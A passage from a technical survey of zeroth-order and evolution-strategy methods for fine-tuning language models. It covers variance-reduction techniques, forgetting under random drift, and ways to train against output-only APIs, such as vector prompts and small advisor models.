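A few perturbations may work less well for outputs unrelated to the training example. If an output's gradient is perpendicular to the training gradient, an exact gradient step leaves that output unchanged to first order, but a step based on a random estimate shifts it slightly in a random direction. In a digit classifier with 29,624 parameters, Li and colleagues found that estimates converged much faster for similar digits, such as 4 and 9, than for dissimilar ones, such as 0 and 1.

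### Many good solutions near the pretrained weights

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) propose that, for any particular task, a large pretrained model is surrounded by so many better models that random guessing finds some without estimating a gradient. They define solution density as the probability that a random perturbation improves a model's score by at least a given margin. This density rose with model size in Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, perturbed with σ = 0.001.

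Gan and Isola tested 500 perturbations on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. Perturbations that did well on one task often did badly on others, and this specialization increased with model size.

Gan and Isola then used random guessing as a training method, called RandOpt. It tries several thousand perturbations, keeps the best 50, and chooses each answer by a vote among those 50 models. With the same training compute, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Voting accounts for much of that result, since the single best perturbation did substantially worse than the 50 combined. Voting also improved the other methods when Gan and Isola applied it to them.

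A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 86.7% on GSM8K with RandOpt, but some of the improvement was superficial. Of the gain, 19.0 percentage points came from questions that the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong.

RandOpt depended on pretraining. It achieved almost nothing with untrained models of any size, did not improve a GPT-2 model with 100 million parameters, and helped only slightly at 0.5 billion. Gan and Isola found the same contrast in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. When the network had been trained on many kinds of curves, randomly perturbed copies of it continued a straight line in many different ways, some of them accurate. Without training, small perturbations hardly changed its predictions.

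Their finding that density rises with size conflicts with the GSM8K results of Liang and colleagues, who also perturbed Qwen models with σ = 0.001 but saw fewer improvements as size increased from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Different grading may partly explain this, since a strict format check leaves more errors that perturbations can fix. Density describes the neighbourhood of a model before fine-tuning, where progress is easiest, so it can't explain the later stages of ES, when Dailey and colleagues found no copy better than the parent.

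Work on intrinsic dimension supports the idea that good solutions are plentiful. A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of random directions in which the weights must be able to move for training to reach a given performance. Aghajanyan and co-workers found that it is surprisingly small for fine-tuning language models, and smaller in larger models. Gan and Isola also cite a 2026 study by Morris and co-workers in which a model learned mathematical reasoning by updating only 13 parameters.

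A low intrinsic dimension implies that the set of good solutions has many dimensions. In three-dimensional space, a random line usually misses a thread but can easily hit a large sheet. Similarly, if a few hundred random directions are enough to reach a good solution in a space of billions of dimensions, the good solutions must extend in almost all of the remaining directions. This fits with flatness, because a model can move within such a set without losing performance. But intrinsic dimension is a different quantity from effective rank, and the experiments on intrinsic dimension used gradients to find the solutions. They show that good solutions exist nearby, but not how many noisy evaluations it takes to reach one.

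### Random drift and forgetting

Sideways movement that doesn't harm the training task may still damage other abilities. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, then mathematics, chemistry and yes/no questions. They used 30 copies, α = 0.00075 and 100 updates per task, and compared the result with GRPO.

If an ES update is almost entirely random, the squared distance from the original weights after T updates should be α²dT/N. The measured distances fit this very closely:

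| After task | Predicted for ES | Measured for ES | Measured for GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

ES moved the weights about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO, and the part of that movement that improved the model was too small to affect the total distance. Yet the two methods reached similar accuracy, with ES scoring 75.1% and GRPO 74.5% after 100 updates on Countdown alone. Hoy and colleagues also tested models on the straight line between the final ES and GRPO weights and found no sharp drop in accuracy anywhere along it. This is direct evidence that a model's weights can move very far in random directions without much harm to its accuracy on the tasks it is being trained for.

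On other tasks the tolerance was only partial. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four stages with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the score rose 2.2 points with ES and fell 1.3 with GRPO. Training on mathematics changed the model's output probabilities on chemistry questions much more with ES than with GRPO. With 300 updates per task, ES reached its best accuracy on each task separately, but training on the tasks in sequence made the model markedly worse at the earlier ones.

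Abdi and colleagues, who found that ES causes forgetting, used smaller models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. According to Hoy and colleagues, Abdi's group attributed the forgetting to larger updates that change nearly all the weights. The drift formula suggests two remedies, halving α or using four times as many copies. Either halves the distance for a given number of updates, although a smaller α also slows learning.

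In *HYPER-ES*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) go further and call direct ES "ineffective and unstable" for large language models. They prove that even the best-aligned perturbation in a population of practical size becomes perpendicular to the gradient as the number of parameters grows. They also prove that if the updates' component along the gradient is negligible, their perpendicular components accumulate into a large drift.

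Both statements are correct, but they don't imply that ES is ineffective. Neither accounts for curvature, and ES has substantially improved models with 7 billion or more parameters even though its perturbations were almost perpendicular to the gradient. The claim that it is unstable has better support, from the forgetting and from the declines in reward that Liang and colleagues observed.

As an alternative, Gu and colleagues use gradients to find the useful directions and ES only to combine them. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, they do ten GRPO runs of seven steps each on different subsets of the data. They then use CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns which directions to vary most, to search over 960 numbers that control how to merge the ten updates. On models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, this method, Hyper-ES, scored up to one percentage point higher than GRPO with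 about 10% fewer gradient updates. A trainer with forward-only access could not use it, because the GRPO runs require backpropagation.

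## Methods that reduce the variance and what they give up

Low curvature can make noisy gradient estimates tolerable, but MeZO still scored several points below backpropagation on some tasks and took many more updates. Researchers have since tried to improve on it by testing more perturbations per update, perturbing fewer dimensions, or choosing better directions. All these methods require changing the model's weights and running it again, so people who can only see its outputs can't use them. Some also require reading or altering the computation inside its layers.

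### More directions or more updates

MeZO tests one direction per update with two forward passes, each a run of the model on a batch. Averaging N directions makes the estimate more accurate but leaves fewer updates for the same number of passes. The effective-rank formula from the previous section shows how this balances out. If κ = 1 + (r + 1)/N, one update achieves N/(N + r + 1) as much as an exact one, so each direction contributes

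1/(N + r + 1)

With an effective rank r of 100, each direction yields 1/102 of the progress of an exact update when N, the number of directions averaged, is 1. That falls to 1/131 when N is 30 and 1/201 when N is 100. Averaging more directions never increases the progress per direction, but it reduces it only slightly while N is far below r. Even then, the trainer has to raise the learning rate as N grows. If the rate stays low, a more accurate estimate makes about the same progress per update, and most of the extra passes are wasted.

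Parfenov, Evseev and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Order Optimization for LLM Fine-Tuning via Learnable Direction Sampling*, compared two passes per update with six, with the total number of passes fixed. They trained OPT-1.3B and RoBERTa-large to classify reviews by sentiment, using three optimizers, with and without LoRA. Using two passes per update, which allowed more updates, did better in all 12 comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points.

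By contrast, *Low-Rank Curvature for Zeroth-Order Optimization in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Seung, Lee and Ko, 2026) reports that six passes per update work better than two or three. The two findings need not conflict, because Seung's group ended each run when it stopped improving, so a run with more accurate updates could continue longer. They also trained without prompts, which makes the task much harder for MeZO.

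As with ES, several processors can test different directions at the same time, so averaging can take less time than a count of passes would imply.

### A separate perturbation for every example

MeZO uses the same perturbation for every example in a batch. Ren and colleagues showed that giving each example its own perturbation would make the gradient estimate much more accurate, but this would seem to require a separate copy of the weights for each example.

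*GRZO* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the copies by changing only signs. For each weight matrix, it draws one noise matrix U that all the examples share. For each example, it draws a list s of random signs for the layer's inputs and a list t for its outputs. The noise on the weight in row i and column j is then tᵢUᵢⱼsⱼ, which differs from example to example. GRZO applies this noise by flipping the signs of the inputs according to s, multiplying by U, and flipping the signs of the results according to t. The multiplication by U takes the most computation, and all the examples share it.

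GRZO measures each example's change in loss, divides it by the standard deviation across the batch, and uses the result to weight that example's perturbation. Whether a batch of B examples is then worth B directions depends on how similar their gradients are. If ν² is the variance of the gradient between examples, Tan and colleagues calculate that the variance falls by a factor of

(B + ν²/‖g‖²)/(1 + ν²/‖g‖²)

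For a batch of 16, this is 16 if all the examples have the same gradient, 8.5 if ν² equals ‖g‖², and 1.9 if ν² is 15 times ‖g‖². MeZO already averages out the differences between examples, so GRZO can reduce only the error from the random direction.

On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, GRZO averaged 78.6% across nine tasks, compared with 75.6% for MeZO (scores are accuracy or F1, depending on the task). Both methods used 20,000 updates with two passes per update. Adam with backpropagation averaged 84.7%, so GRZO closed about a third of the gap between MeZO and Adam. The largest gains over MeZO were on DROP, from 57.1% to 65.0%, and RTE, from 74.4% to 81.6%.

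Each GRZO update took 23% longer. Training diverged with batches of 4 and was unstable with batches of 8, because a standard deviation estimated from so few loss changes is unreliable. GRZO also requires a separate loss for each example and must change the computation in every linear layer.

### Perturbing fewer dimensions

An obvious way to reduce the error is to perturb fewer values. SubZero, from Yu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of LLMs in Random Subspaces*, does this for a weight matrix with m rows and n columns as follows:

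1. Draw a random m × r matrix U and a random n × r matrix V, each with perpendicular columns of length 1.
2. At each update, draw a new r × r matrix Z of Gaussian numbers, and use UZVᵀ as the perturbation.
3. After a fixed number of updates, such as 1,000, draw new matrices U and V.

With r = 64, SubZero needs 4,096 random numbers to perturb a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, instead of 16.8 million. Its estimates stay within one subspace until the thin matrices U and V change. EGGROLL also uses thin matrices, but it changes both for every perturbation, so its estimates cover all the weights and still have high variance.

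Let q be the number of values in Z, added up over all the matrices. Yu and colleagues prove that the average squared length of the estimate is q + 2 times the squared length of the gradient's projection onto the subspace. For the whole gradient with ordinary Gaussian noise, the factor is d + 2. This is a large reduction in variance, but the projection is not the whole gradient. If the weight matrices all have the same shape, a random subspace contains on average a fraction q/d of the squared gradient. The estimate's squared alignment with the projection averages 1/q, so its squared alignment with the full gradient averages

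(1/q) × (q/d) = 1/d

SubZero estimates the gradient only within a randomly chosen subspace. This reduces the estimate's error because the estimate no longer tries to capture most of the gradient. Its average is the same as that of MeZO's estimate, so the number of updates in SubZero's convergence bound still grows in proportion to the number of parameters, d.

Restricting perturbations to a subspace helps if the subspace contains a larger share of the squared gradient than of the curvature. When each update uses few directions, the descent lemma implies that the best decrease in loss is roughly proportional to the squared gradient within the subspace divided by the total curvature within it. A subspace with half the squared gradient and a tenth of the curvature would therefore allow about five times the decrease per update that the full space allows. A random subspace contains about the same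 share of both, so it should give little advantage.

In experiments, SubZero did somewhat better than this argument predicts. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-13B on 11 tasks, using 20,000 updates of two passes each. SubZero's scores were on average 1.89% higher than MeZO's in relative terms, and 1.57% higher with LoRA. Accuracy was 0.7 to 5.4 points lower when the subspaces defined by U and V stayed fixed for all 20,000 updates than when they were redrawn every 1,000.

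*Enhancing Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning for Language Models with Low-Rank Structures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents LOZO, which perturbs each weight matrix by a low-rank product UVᵀ. LOZO redraws U at every update but keeps V for 50 or 100 updates, with a rank between 2 and 8. It uses low-rank perturbations because the gradient matrices in language-model fine-tuning have only a few large singular values, so low-rank matrices can approximate them well. But a random low-rank matrix need not point in directions similar to the gradient's.

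With two passes per update, LOZO raised OPT-13B's average score on 11 tasks from 68.8% to 70.6%. On six tasks with OPT-66B, the average rose from 73.9% to 75.0%. Fixing V also reduces the memory needed for momentum, a running average of past updates that normally takes as much memory as the model. LOZO only needs to average the much smaller matrices U, weighted by the measured slopes. On RoBERTa-large, LOZO with momentum used 2.84 gigabytes, compared with 5.89 for MeZO with momentum.

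These gains are smaller than the differences between the MeZO scores that different groups report. On RTE with OPT-13B, Malladi and colleagues reported 66.1% for MeZO, Chen and colleagues 68.2%, and Yu and colleagues 71.5%. LOZO's 70.4% is higher than the first two figures and lower than the third. Ouyang, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested LOZO without prompts in *ENGINE*, and it averaged below MeZO on three of four models.

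Sparse masks reduce dimensions more simply, by perturbing only some of the weights. Unlike a random subspace, a good mask could favour weights with more than their share of the gradient, but results vary greatly between tasks. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the sparse-mask method Sparse-MeZO beat MeZO by 5.4 points on RTE but was 10.8 points worse on ReCoRD. Its scores averaged 0.10% below MeZO's in relative terms, and 5.79% below with LoRA. Tan and colleagues report averages of 74.6% for Sparse-MeZO and 76.6% for MeZO on five tasks with Llama 3.

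### Noise shaped by curvature

Another approach keeps all the dimensions but perturbs some directions more than others. LOREN (Seung and colleagues) uses small perturbations in directions where the loss curves sharply and larger ones where it is flat.

Suppose a quadratic loss has a curvature of 100 along one parameter and 1 along another, and the parameters are 0.1 and 1 away from their best values. The slopes are 10 and 1, so a step along the gradient would mostly change the parameter that is already closer. LOREN would ideally give the noise a variance of 1/100 for the sharply curved parameter and 1 for the other. Multiplying the measured slope by this noise gives an average estimate of 10 × 1/100 = 0.1 and 1 × 1 = 1, which are the distances to the best values.

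LOREN's gradient estimate is biased because its average is the gradient multiplied by the noise's covariance matrix. This bias is useful if LOREN has estimated the curvature correctly. To save memory, LOREN assumes that each weight matrix has one sharply curved direction, shared by every row, and stores only one vector per matrix. It learns this vector from the same losses it uses to update the weights, so this takes no extra passes.

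On four language tasks with RoBERTa-large, LOREN averaged 70.1% and MeZO 58.4%. Both used six passes per update and no prompts. Two thirds of the difference came from sentiment classification, where MeZO scored 54.8%, barely better than guessing. Ouyang and colleagues found a similar 12-point advantage for LOREN on GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), but on OPT-2.7B, Llama 3 8B and OPT-13B, their averages for the two methods differed by only 0.1 points. The size of the gain evidently depends more on the choice of model than on any general reduction in variance.

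ENGINE combines LOREN with a subspace. It trains a LoRA adapter for 60 passes through the data, adds it to the model's weights, and then trains all the weights for another 60 passes. The LoRA phase perturbs far fewer values than the full phase, which can make changes that the adapter can't.

During the LoRA phase, ENGINE also corrects for curvature that the adapter's parameters do not capture. Scaling the full gradient for curvature and then converting it to the adapter's parameters gives a different direction from converting first and scaling afterwards, and ENGINE adds part of this difference to each adapter update. Without curvature scaling, no correction would be necessary, because the exact gradient for the full weights determines the exact gradient for the adapter. The correction changes the update's direction but keeps it within the adapter's subspace.

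Ouyang and colleagues prove that an exact correction removes the bias without adding variance. In training, however, ENGINE has to estimate both the gradient and the curvature, and the estimated correction may add errors of its own. Following LOREN's set-up, they compared the methods on 16 combinations of model and task, and ENGINE had these average accuracies:

| Model | MeZO | LOREN | ENGINE without correction | ENGINE |
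|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 59.4% | 71.4% | 70.8% | 73.4% |
| OPT-2.7B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 71.8% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.5% | 63.6% | 63.2% | 64.7% |
| OPT-13B | 63.3% | 63.4% | 64.0% | 66.4% |

Alternating between the two spaces gave mixed results on its own, but the correction improved the average on every model. On one task with Llama 3, ENGINE reached LOREN's best accuracy with 2.61 times fewer passes, the largest saving reported.

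### Learned directions

The noise in all the methods above has a mean of zero. Parfenov and colleagues instead learn a mean direction μ, so that perturbations cluster around directions that have recently worked well. Each update takes six passes:

1. Draw five candidate directions around μ and measure the loss after a small step along each.
2. Pick the candidate with the lowest loss, measure the loss on its opposite side, and use the difference to update the model.
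3. Move μ towards the candidates that did better than average and away from the others.

If μ pointed along the gradient, a few perturbations would be enough however many parameters the model had. Parfenov and colleagues prove a convergence guarantee that does not contain d, but it assumes that μ starts out well aligned with the gradient and that the trainer knows exactly how to improve the alignment. In practice, the algorithm has to learn the d entries of μ from a handful of losses. High dimension then makes it hard to estimate μ rather than the gradient, although the algorithm can spread the work of estimating μ over many updates if the gradient changes slowly. Storing μ also takes as much memory as the parameters being trained, and always testing directions near μ biases the gradient estimate.

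On sentiment classification again, and with the same total number of passes, learned directions raised OPT-1.3B's accuracy from the 92.8% reached with MeZO's update rule to 93.5% when all the weights were trainable. RoBERTa-large's accuracy rose from 89.9% to 90.9%. The gain was larger for OPT-1.3B with LoRA, from 85.4% to 91.6%, but the baseline was weak, since two other optimizers had reached 91–92% in that setting without learned directions.

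### Noise shaped by a layer's inputs

Züge and colleagues pointed out that noise in weights that a layer's inputs don't use has no effect on the layer's output. *An Educated Guess* builds on this with a family of methods called SZO-κ (κ here is a setting of the method, not the slowdown factor). These methods resemble Kang and colleagues' restriction of noise to real patterns of activity, but they perturb weights instead of units.

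SZO-κ collects a layer's inputs over a batch and finds the main directions in which they vary. The noise along each direction has a variance proportional to λ^κ, where λ measures how strong the inputs are in that direction. Suppose there are two directions, with λ equal to 9 and 1:

| κ | Share of noise variance, strong direction | Share, weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
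| 2 | 98.8% | 1.2% |

Setting κ to 0 gives ordinary weight perturbation. As κ grows, the noise concentrates on the strongest direction, which lowers the variance but underestimates the gradient elsewhere. On average, the estimate along each of the two directions is the true slope multiplied by that direction's share in the table. No share is negative, so the average update still points downhill. Dividing by the shares would remove the bias but amplify the noise in the weak direction.

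Setting κ = 1 beat ordinary weight perturbation by 3.5 to 15 percentage points on two image classifiers, a small two-layer network and a six-layer convolutional network. Alignment with the true gradient rose steadily up to κ = 1 and levelled off by about κ = 2. On the convolutional network, concentrating all the noise on the strongest direction helped early in training, but the resulting bias reduced the advantage later.

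The biased estimates did better than the unbiased ones on that network, but they also used more information. SZO-κ received a separate loss for each of the 128 images in a batch, while weight perturbation received only one loss for the whole batch. In an ordinary linear layer with separate losses, SZO-κ with any κ above zero is the same as node perturbation, which is unbiased. In the comparison, both methods perturbed one layer at a time, and *An Educated Guess* did not test them on a language model.

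### Why separate step sizes add little

Adam divides each parameter's update by the typical size of that parameter's past gradients. Several zeroth-order methods do the same with estimated gradients. Dbouk, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2026), in *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, show why this has little to work with. For Gaussian noise and N directions, the average square of the estimated slope for parameter j is

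(‖g‖² + gⱼ²)/N + gⱼ²

The term ‖g‖² is the same for every parameter. Suppose a model has a million parameters, nearly all with a slope of about 1, and one with a slope of 10. The steeper parameter's squared slope is 100 times the typical value, but with N = 1 the square of its estimate averages about 1,000,200, compared with 1,000,002 for a typical parameter, a difference of 0.02%. Adam would therefore give both parameters practically the same step size, while storing a separate number for each.

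Dbouk and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA to summarize news articles and found that plain zeroth-order updates matched zeroth-order Adam when both had well-chosen learning rates. Their method, MEAZO, scales the whole update using a single stored number, a running average of the squared slope along the tested directions. It performs about as well as zeroth-order Adam and is less sensitive than plain updates to a poorly chosen learning rate.

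Adam sometimes seems to help MeZO a great deal, possibly because it rescales the whole update when the gradient grows or shrinks. That alone could greatly improve a run with an unsuitable learning rate. In Seung and colleagues' comparison on RoBERTa-large, MeZO with Adam averaged 73.6%, above both plain MeZO and LOREN. Ouyang and colleagues found that MeZO with Adam beat plain MeZO by 12 points on GPT-2-XL but did slightly worse on the three larger models.

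### What access each method needs

With forward-only access, a trainer who has the model's weights and code can use every method in this section, but one who can only load new weights into a sealed device cannot read the model's activations or change how its layers compute.

| Method | Scores needed | Access beyond changing weights and measuring scores |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging more directions, MEAZO | One per batch | None |
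| SubZero, LOZO, LOREN, ENGINE | One per batch | None, but the trainer must know which weights form each matrix |
| Learned directions | One per batch | None, but storage for μ |
| GRZO | One per example | Changing the computation inside each linear layer |
| SZO-κ | One per batch or example | Reading each layer's inputs |

Averaging, learned directions and MEAZO's single scale do not depend on a network's structure, so they would work equally well on any other list of numbers that affects the score, such as a vector in the model's input.

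## What can be perturbed through an output-only API

An API caller can perturb neither the weights nor the activations of the served model, so none of the methods described so far can train it, however low their variance. The fourth premise of the pessimistic case, that training a model through an API requires perturbing as many values as the model has parameters, is mistaken.

The caller can perturb only their own side of the API, either the input or a program that prepares inputs and handles outputs. In the variance formulas, d is then the size of whatever is perturbed, regardless of the size of the model behind the API.

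| What the caller changes | Number of trained values | What the API must allow |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt made of vectors | 51,200, or 500 within a random subspace | Vectors as input |
| The pixels of an attached image | 30,000 for 100 × 100 pixels in colour | Images as input |
| The wording of a prompt | None that can change by a small amount | Text |
| A small model that writes advice | Billions, but none need perturbing | Text |
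| A small model that routes calls | Under 20,000 | Text |
| A small model that adjusts outputs | Billions, but none need perturbing | Token probabilities as output |

### Prompts made of vectors

A language model first converts each input token into a vector. If an API accepted vectors directly, a caller could send ones that match no token and adjust them by tiny amounts. Sun and colleagues designed Black-Box Tuning for such an API in 2022. Their prompt, placed in front of the text, was 50 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, or 51,200 numbers in total.

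They searched for a good prompt with CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that learns which directions to vary most. It stores a matrix with d² entries, which would be 2.6 billion for the whole prompt, so they searched a random subspace of 500 dimensions instead:

1. Choose a starting prompt p₀ and a fixed random matrix A with 51,200 rows and 500 columns.
2. Draw 20 lists of 500 numbers from the current search distribution.
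3. For each list z, send the prompt p₀ + Az with all the training examples in one API call, and compute the loss from the scores returned for the possible answer words.
4. Shift the search distribution towards the lists with the lowest losses.
5. Repeat until the budget of 8,000 calls runs out, which takes 400 rounds.

Every call used the same examples, so the loss had no sampling noise. If ordinary weight perturbation tested 20 directions in this subspace, its alignment with the gradient there would be about 0.20, compared with 0.02 for the full prompt. But a random subspace contains little of the full gradient, so the method depends on the subspace containing a good prompt. Sun and colleagues expected it to because of Aghajanyan's work on intrinsic dimension, where training in a few hundred random directions reached 90% of full fine-tuning performance. In their own tests, 200 dimensions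 worked best on one task and 500 on another.

The model was RoBERTa-large, with 16 training examples per class. The table gives average scores in per cent (accuracy, or F1 for one of the paired tasks), grouped by whether a task involves one text or a pair of texts:

| Method | Four single-text tasks | Three paired-text tasks | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt, no training | 71.9 | 50.0 | 62.6 |
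| Vector prompt, backpropagation | 75.5 | 47.5 | 63.5 |
| The same, with a pretrained prompt for pairs | 75.5 | 73.1 | 74.4 |
| Black-Box Tuning | 87.6 | 53.6 | 73.0 |
| The same, with a pretrained prompt for pairs | 87.6 | 79.0 | 83.9 |
| All weights, backpropagation | 90.4 | 63.5 | 78.9 |

Sun and colleagues say that Black-Box Tuning surpasses full fine-tuning, but on average it does so only with a prompt pretrained on MNLI, a public dataset that asks whether one sentence implies another. Two of the three sentence-pair tasks ask the same question, and full fine-tuning did not have this advantage. Without the pretrained prompt, full fine-tuning was 5.9 points better on average. The gap was largest on the third sentence-pair task, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. Black-Box Tuning scored 61.6% on it and full fine-tuning 77.4%. Among the single-text tasks, the gap was largest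 on one with 14 classes, where the scores were 87.8% and 98.0%.

Black-Box Tuning did better than backpropagation on the same kind of prompt, by 9.5 points on average, with or without the pretrained prompt. Backpropagation lowered the training loss faster, and Sun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the few examples. Search noise was evidently not what limited Black-Box Tuning. Sun and colleagues also tried optimizing accuracy instead of the smooth loss, which worked much worse. Malladi and colleagues later found the same with MeZO on one of their tasks.

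Some successors need even more access. According to Nakajima and colleagues, BBTv2 and BBT-RGB train additional vectors at every layer of the model.

*Sharpness-Aware Black-Box Optimization* (Ye, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) perturbs only the input, but aims to find prompts that work better on new examples. The method trains a Gaussian distribution over prompts instead of a single prompt. For each update, it samples from the distribution, estimates which small shift of the distribution would raise the average loss most, samples from the shifted distribution, and uses those losses to update the original. This favours regions where the loss stays low after small changes. The gradient estimate applies the one-sided weight-perturbation formula to the prompt, so its error still grows with the number of values in the prompt.

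*ZIP* (2025) compares zeroth-order training with backpropagation on prompts for vision-language models, which process both images and text. On 11 datasets, zeroth-order training did worse as the number of prompt parameters grew. The second and third premises can therefore matter to a caller too, but with the number of prompt parameters in place of the number of model parameters.

### What OpenAI's API accepts and returns

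Black-Box Tuning needs an API that accepts vectors and returns scores for candidate words. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main API, lists text, images, audio and files as inputs, so the API cannot take a vector prompt. Nakajima and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Black-Box Tuning cannot work on models that accept only natural language.

OpenAI's API can return log-probabilities along with the text, but not for every model. The entry for 3 September 2026 in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra does not support them, or a custom temperature, which would let the caller control how randomly the model picks its words. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, callers must drop requests for log-probabilities from the whole GPT-6 family unless they turn off the reasoning that the model does before answering. Some models don't allow that:

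| Model | Release in 2026 | Can reasoning be off? | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | No | No |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October | Yes | Only with reasoning off |

GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released on 17 November, has its own guide, and other companies set their own rules.

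In 2024, Nakajima and colleagues classed OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards as grey-box because they disclosed log-probabilities, and Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as black-box because they returned only text. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra is a black box. Anyone training against it has to calculate a score from its written answers, for example by checking whether they are correct. They can't use the smooth loss that Black-Box Tuning and most of the MeZO experiments relied on.

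### Pixels and words

An image is the closest thing to a vector prompt that OpenAI's API accepts, because its pixel values can be changed by small amounts. A caller could attach the same small image to every request and train its pixels. With 30,000 values and one random direction, the estimate's alignment with the true gradient would be about 0.006. The caller could search a random subspace here too. The image would have to reach the model without heavy resizing, because resizing blends neighbouring pixels and would remove much of the perturbation. OpenAI reports that models from GPT-5.6 onwards can take images at their original dimensions.

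Ye and colleagues mention adversarial attacks as an established use of black-box optimization. An attack on an image classifier has an easier goal than training, since it only has to change the answer for one image. A trained image would have to improve the answers to many different questions, and the caller could measure its effect only through the returned text, which often stays the same after a small change in the pixels.

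Words can't change by a small amount, so a written prompt has no gradient to estimate. Most methods instead generate candidate prompts, score them, and keep the best. Nakajima and colleagues describe several variants. APE has a language model propose prompts from labelled examples, then rephrase the ones that score best. GRIPS edits prompts phrase by phrase and keeps the edits that help. ProTeGi has a language model describe a prompt's shortcomings and rewrite the prompt to fix them. The ProTeGi paper calls these written criticisms "gradients", but they don't estimate a slope.

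InstructZero lets the caller vary a continuous input even though the API accepts only text. It searches over vectors that the caller feeds to an open model on their own computer. The open model turns each vector into a written instruction, and the closed model receives only that instruction. But a small change to a vector may leave the instruction unchanged or replace it with a very different one.

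All these methods produce a single prompt for a whole task, which limits how much a caller can teach the system through the prompt alone.

### A small model that writes advice

A caller can also train a small model that writes a different prompt for each question. *ExecTune* (2026) calls such models "guide models" and describes some earlier examples. Directional Stimulus Prompting (2023) trains a small model to write tailored hints. Matryoshka Pilot (2025) trains one to break a complex task into smaller ones over several turns.

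The caller owns the small model and can backpropagate through it, so they don't need to perturb its weights, even if it has billions. The API's answer only has to provide a reward, as in the policy-gradient training described under node perturbation, so the error again doesn't depend directly on the number of weights.

Suppose that for one question, the small model can give advice A or advice B, and gives A with probability 0.6. The closed model answers correctly 70% of the time after A and 50% of the time after B, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. Let u be the logit of A minus the logit of B. The true slope of the expected reward with respect to u is 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.048. With the average reward, 0.62, as the baseline, one API call gives one of four estimates:

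| Advice | Answer | Probability | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 0.42 | 0.152 |
| A | Wrong | 0.18 | −0.248 |
| B | Right | 0.20 | −0.228 |
| B | Wrong | 0.20 | 0.372 |
| Average | | | 0.048 |

The expected squared error is about 24.5 times the square of the true slope, so a single estimate often has the wrong sign. Backpropagation then multiplies the estimate by the exact slope of u with respect to each weight. This scales the true gradient and the error equally, so the relative squared error is the same whether the small model has a thousand weights or 7 billion. Averaging about 245 calls reduces the relative squared error to 0.1. Perturbing 7 billion weights would take about 70 billion directions to reach the same level, even if the closed model's answers had no randomness.

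Real advice contains many tokens, and every uncertain one adds noise, so longer advice makes the estimate less accurate.

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, trained small open models in this way, including a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each question, the advisor writes several pieces of advice, the closed model answers once with each, and GRPO makes the better-rewarded advice more likely. In a variant used for the tax problems, the closed model first attempts the task, the advisor comments on the attempt, and the closed model revises it.

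To save money, Asawa and colleagues trained each advisor with a cheap closed model, then tested the same advisor with a stronger one:

| Task and measure | Closed model | Used in training? | Alone | With trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations, accuracy | GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 64.8% | 76.8% |
| | GPT-5.2 | No | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Translation from Kalamang, text overlap | GPT-4o mini | Yes | 33.1 | 45.8 |
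| | GPT-5 | No | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Fixing software, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | No | 31.7 | 26.3 |

A human expert scored 51.6 on the same measure for Kalamang, a language with very few speakers. In the software task, the advisor was meant to reduce the number of steps without reducing the number of problems fixed, and it did so with both Gemini models. Gemini 3 Pro used 17% fewer steps and Gemini 2.5 Flash used 24.6% fewer, though the paper's abstract mistakenly gives the 24.6% figure for Gemini 3 Pro.

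The advisor's training was necessary. On the tax problems, an untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a single prompt after reviewing sample answers, reached 58.4% with the same number of reward evaluations and also failed to improve the translations. The trained advisor's gain on the tax problems is the largest on a recent model, but the test set contained only 25 problems.

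In another experiment, each of five users had a preferred review length, between 10 and 1,000 words, and the advisor had to discover it from rewards alone. GPT-4o mini then earned 0.94 out of 1, more than it earned when Asawa and colleagues wrote every user's exact preference into the prompt.

The advisor's instructions in that experiment included a hint to consider length. Without the hint, the advisor scored 0.749 after 5 passes through the training data and needed 20 passes to catch up. Policy-gradient training can reinforce only advice that the small model happens to write, so a task can be slow to learn even if the number of weights adds no noise.

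### Small models that route calls or choose answers

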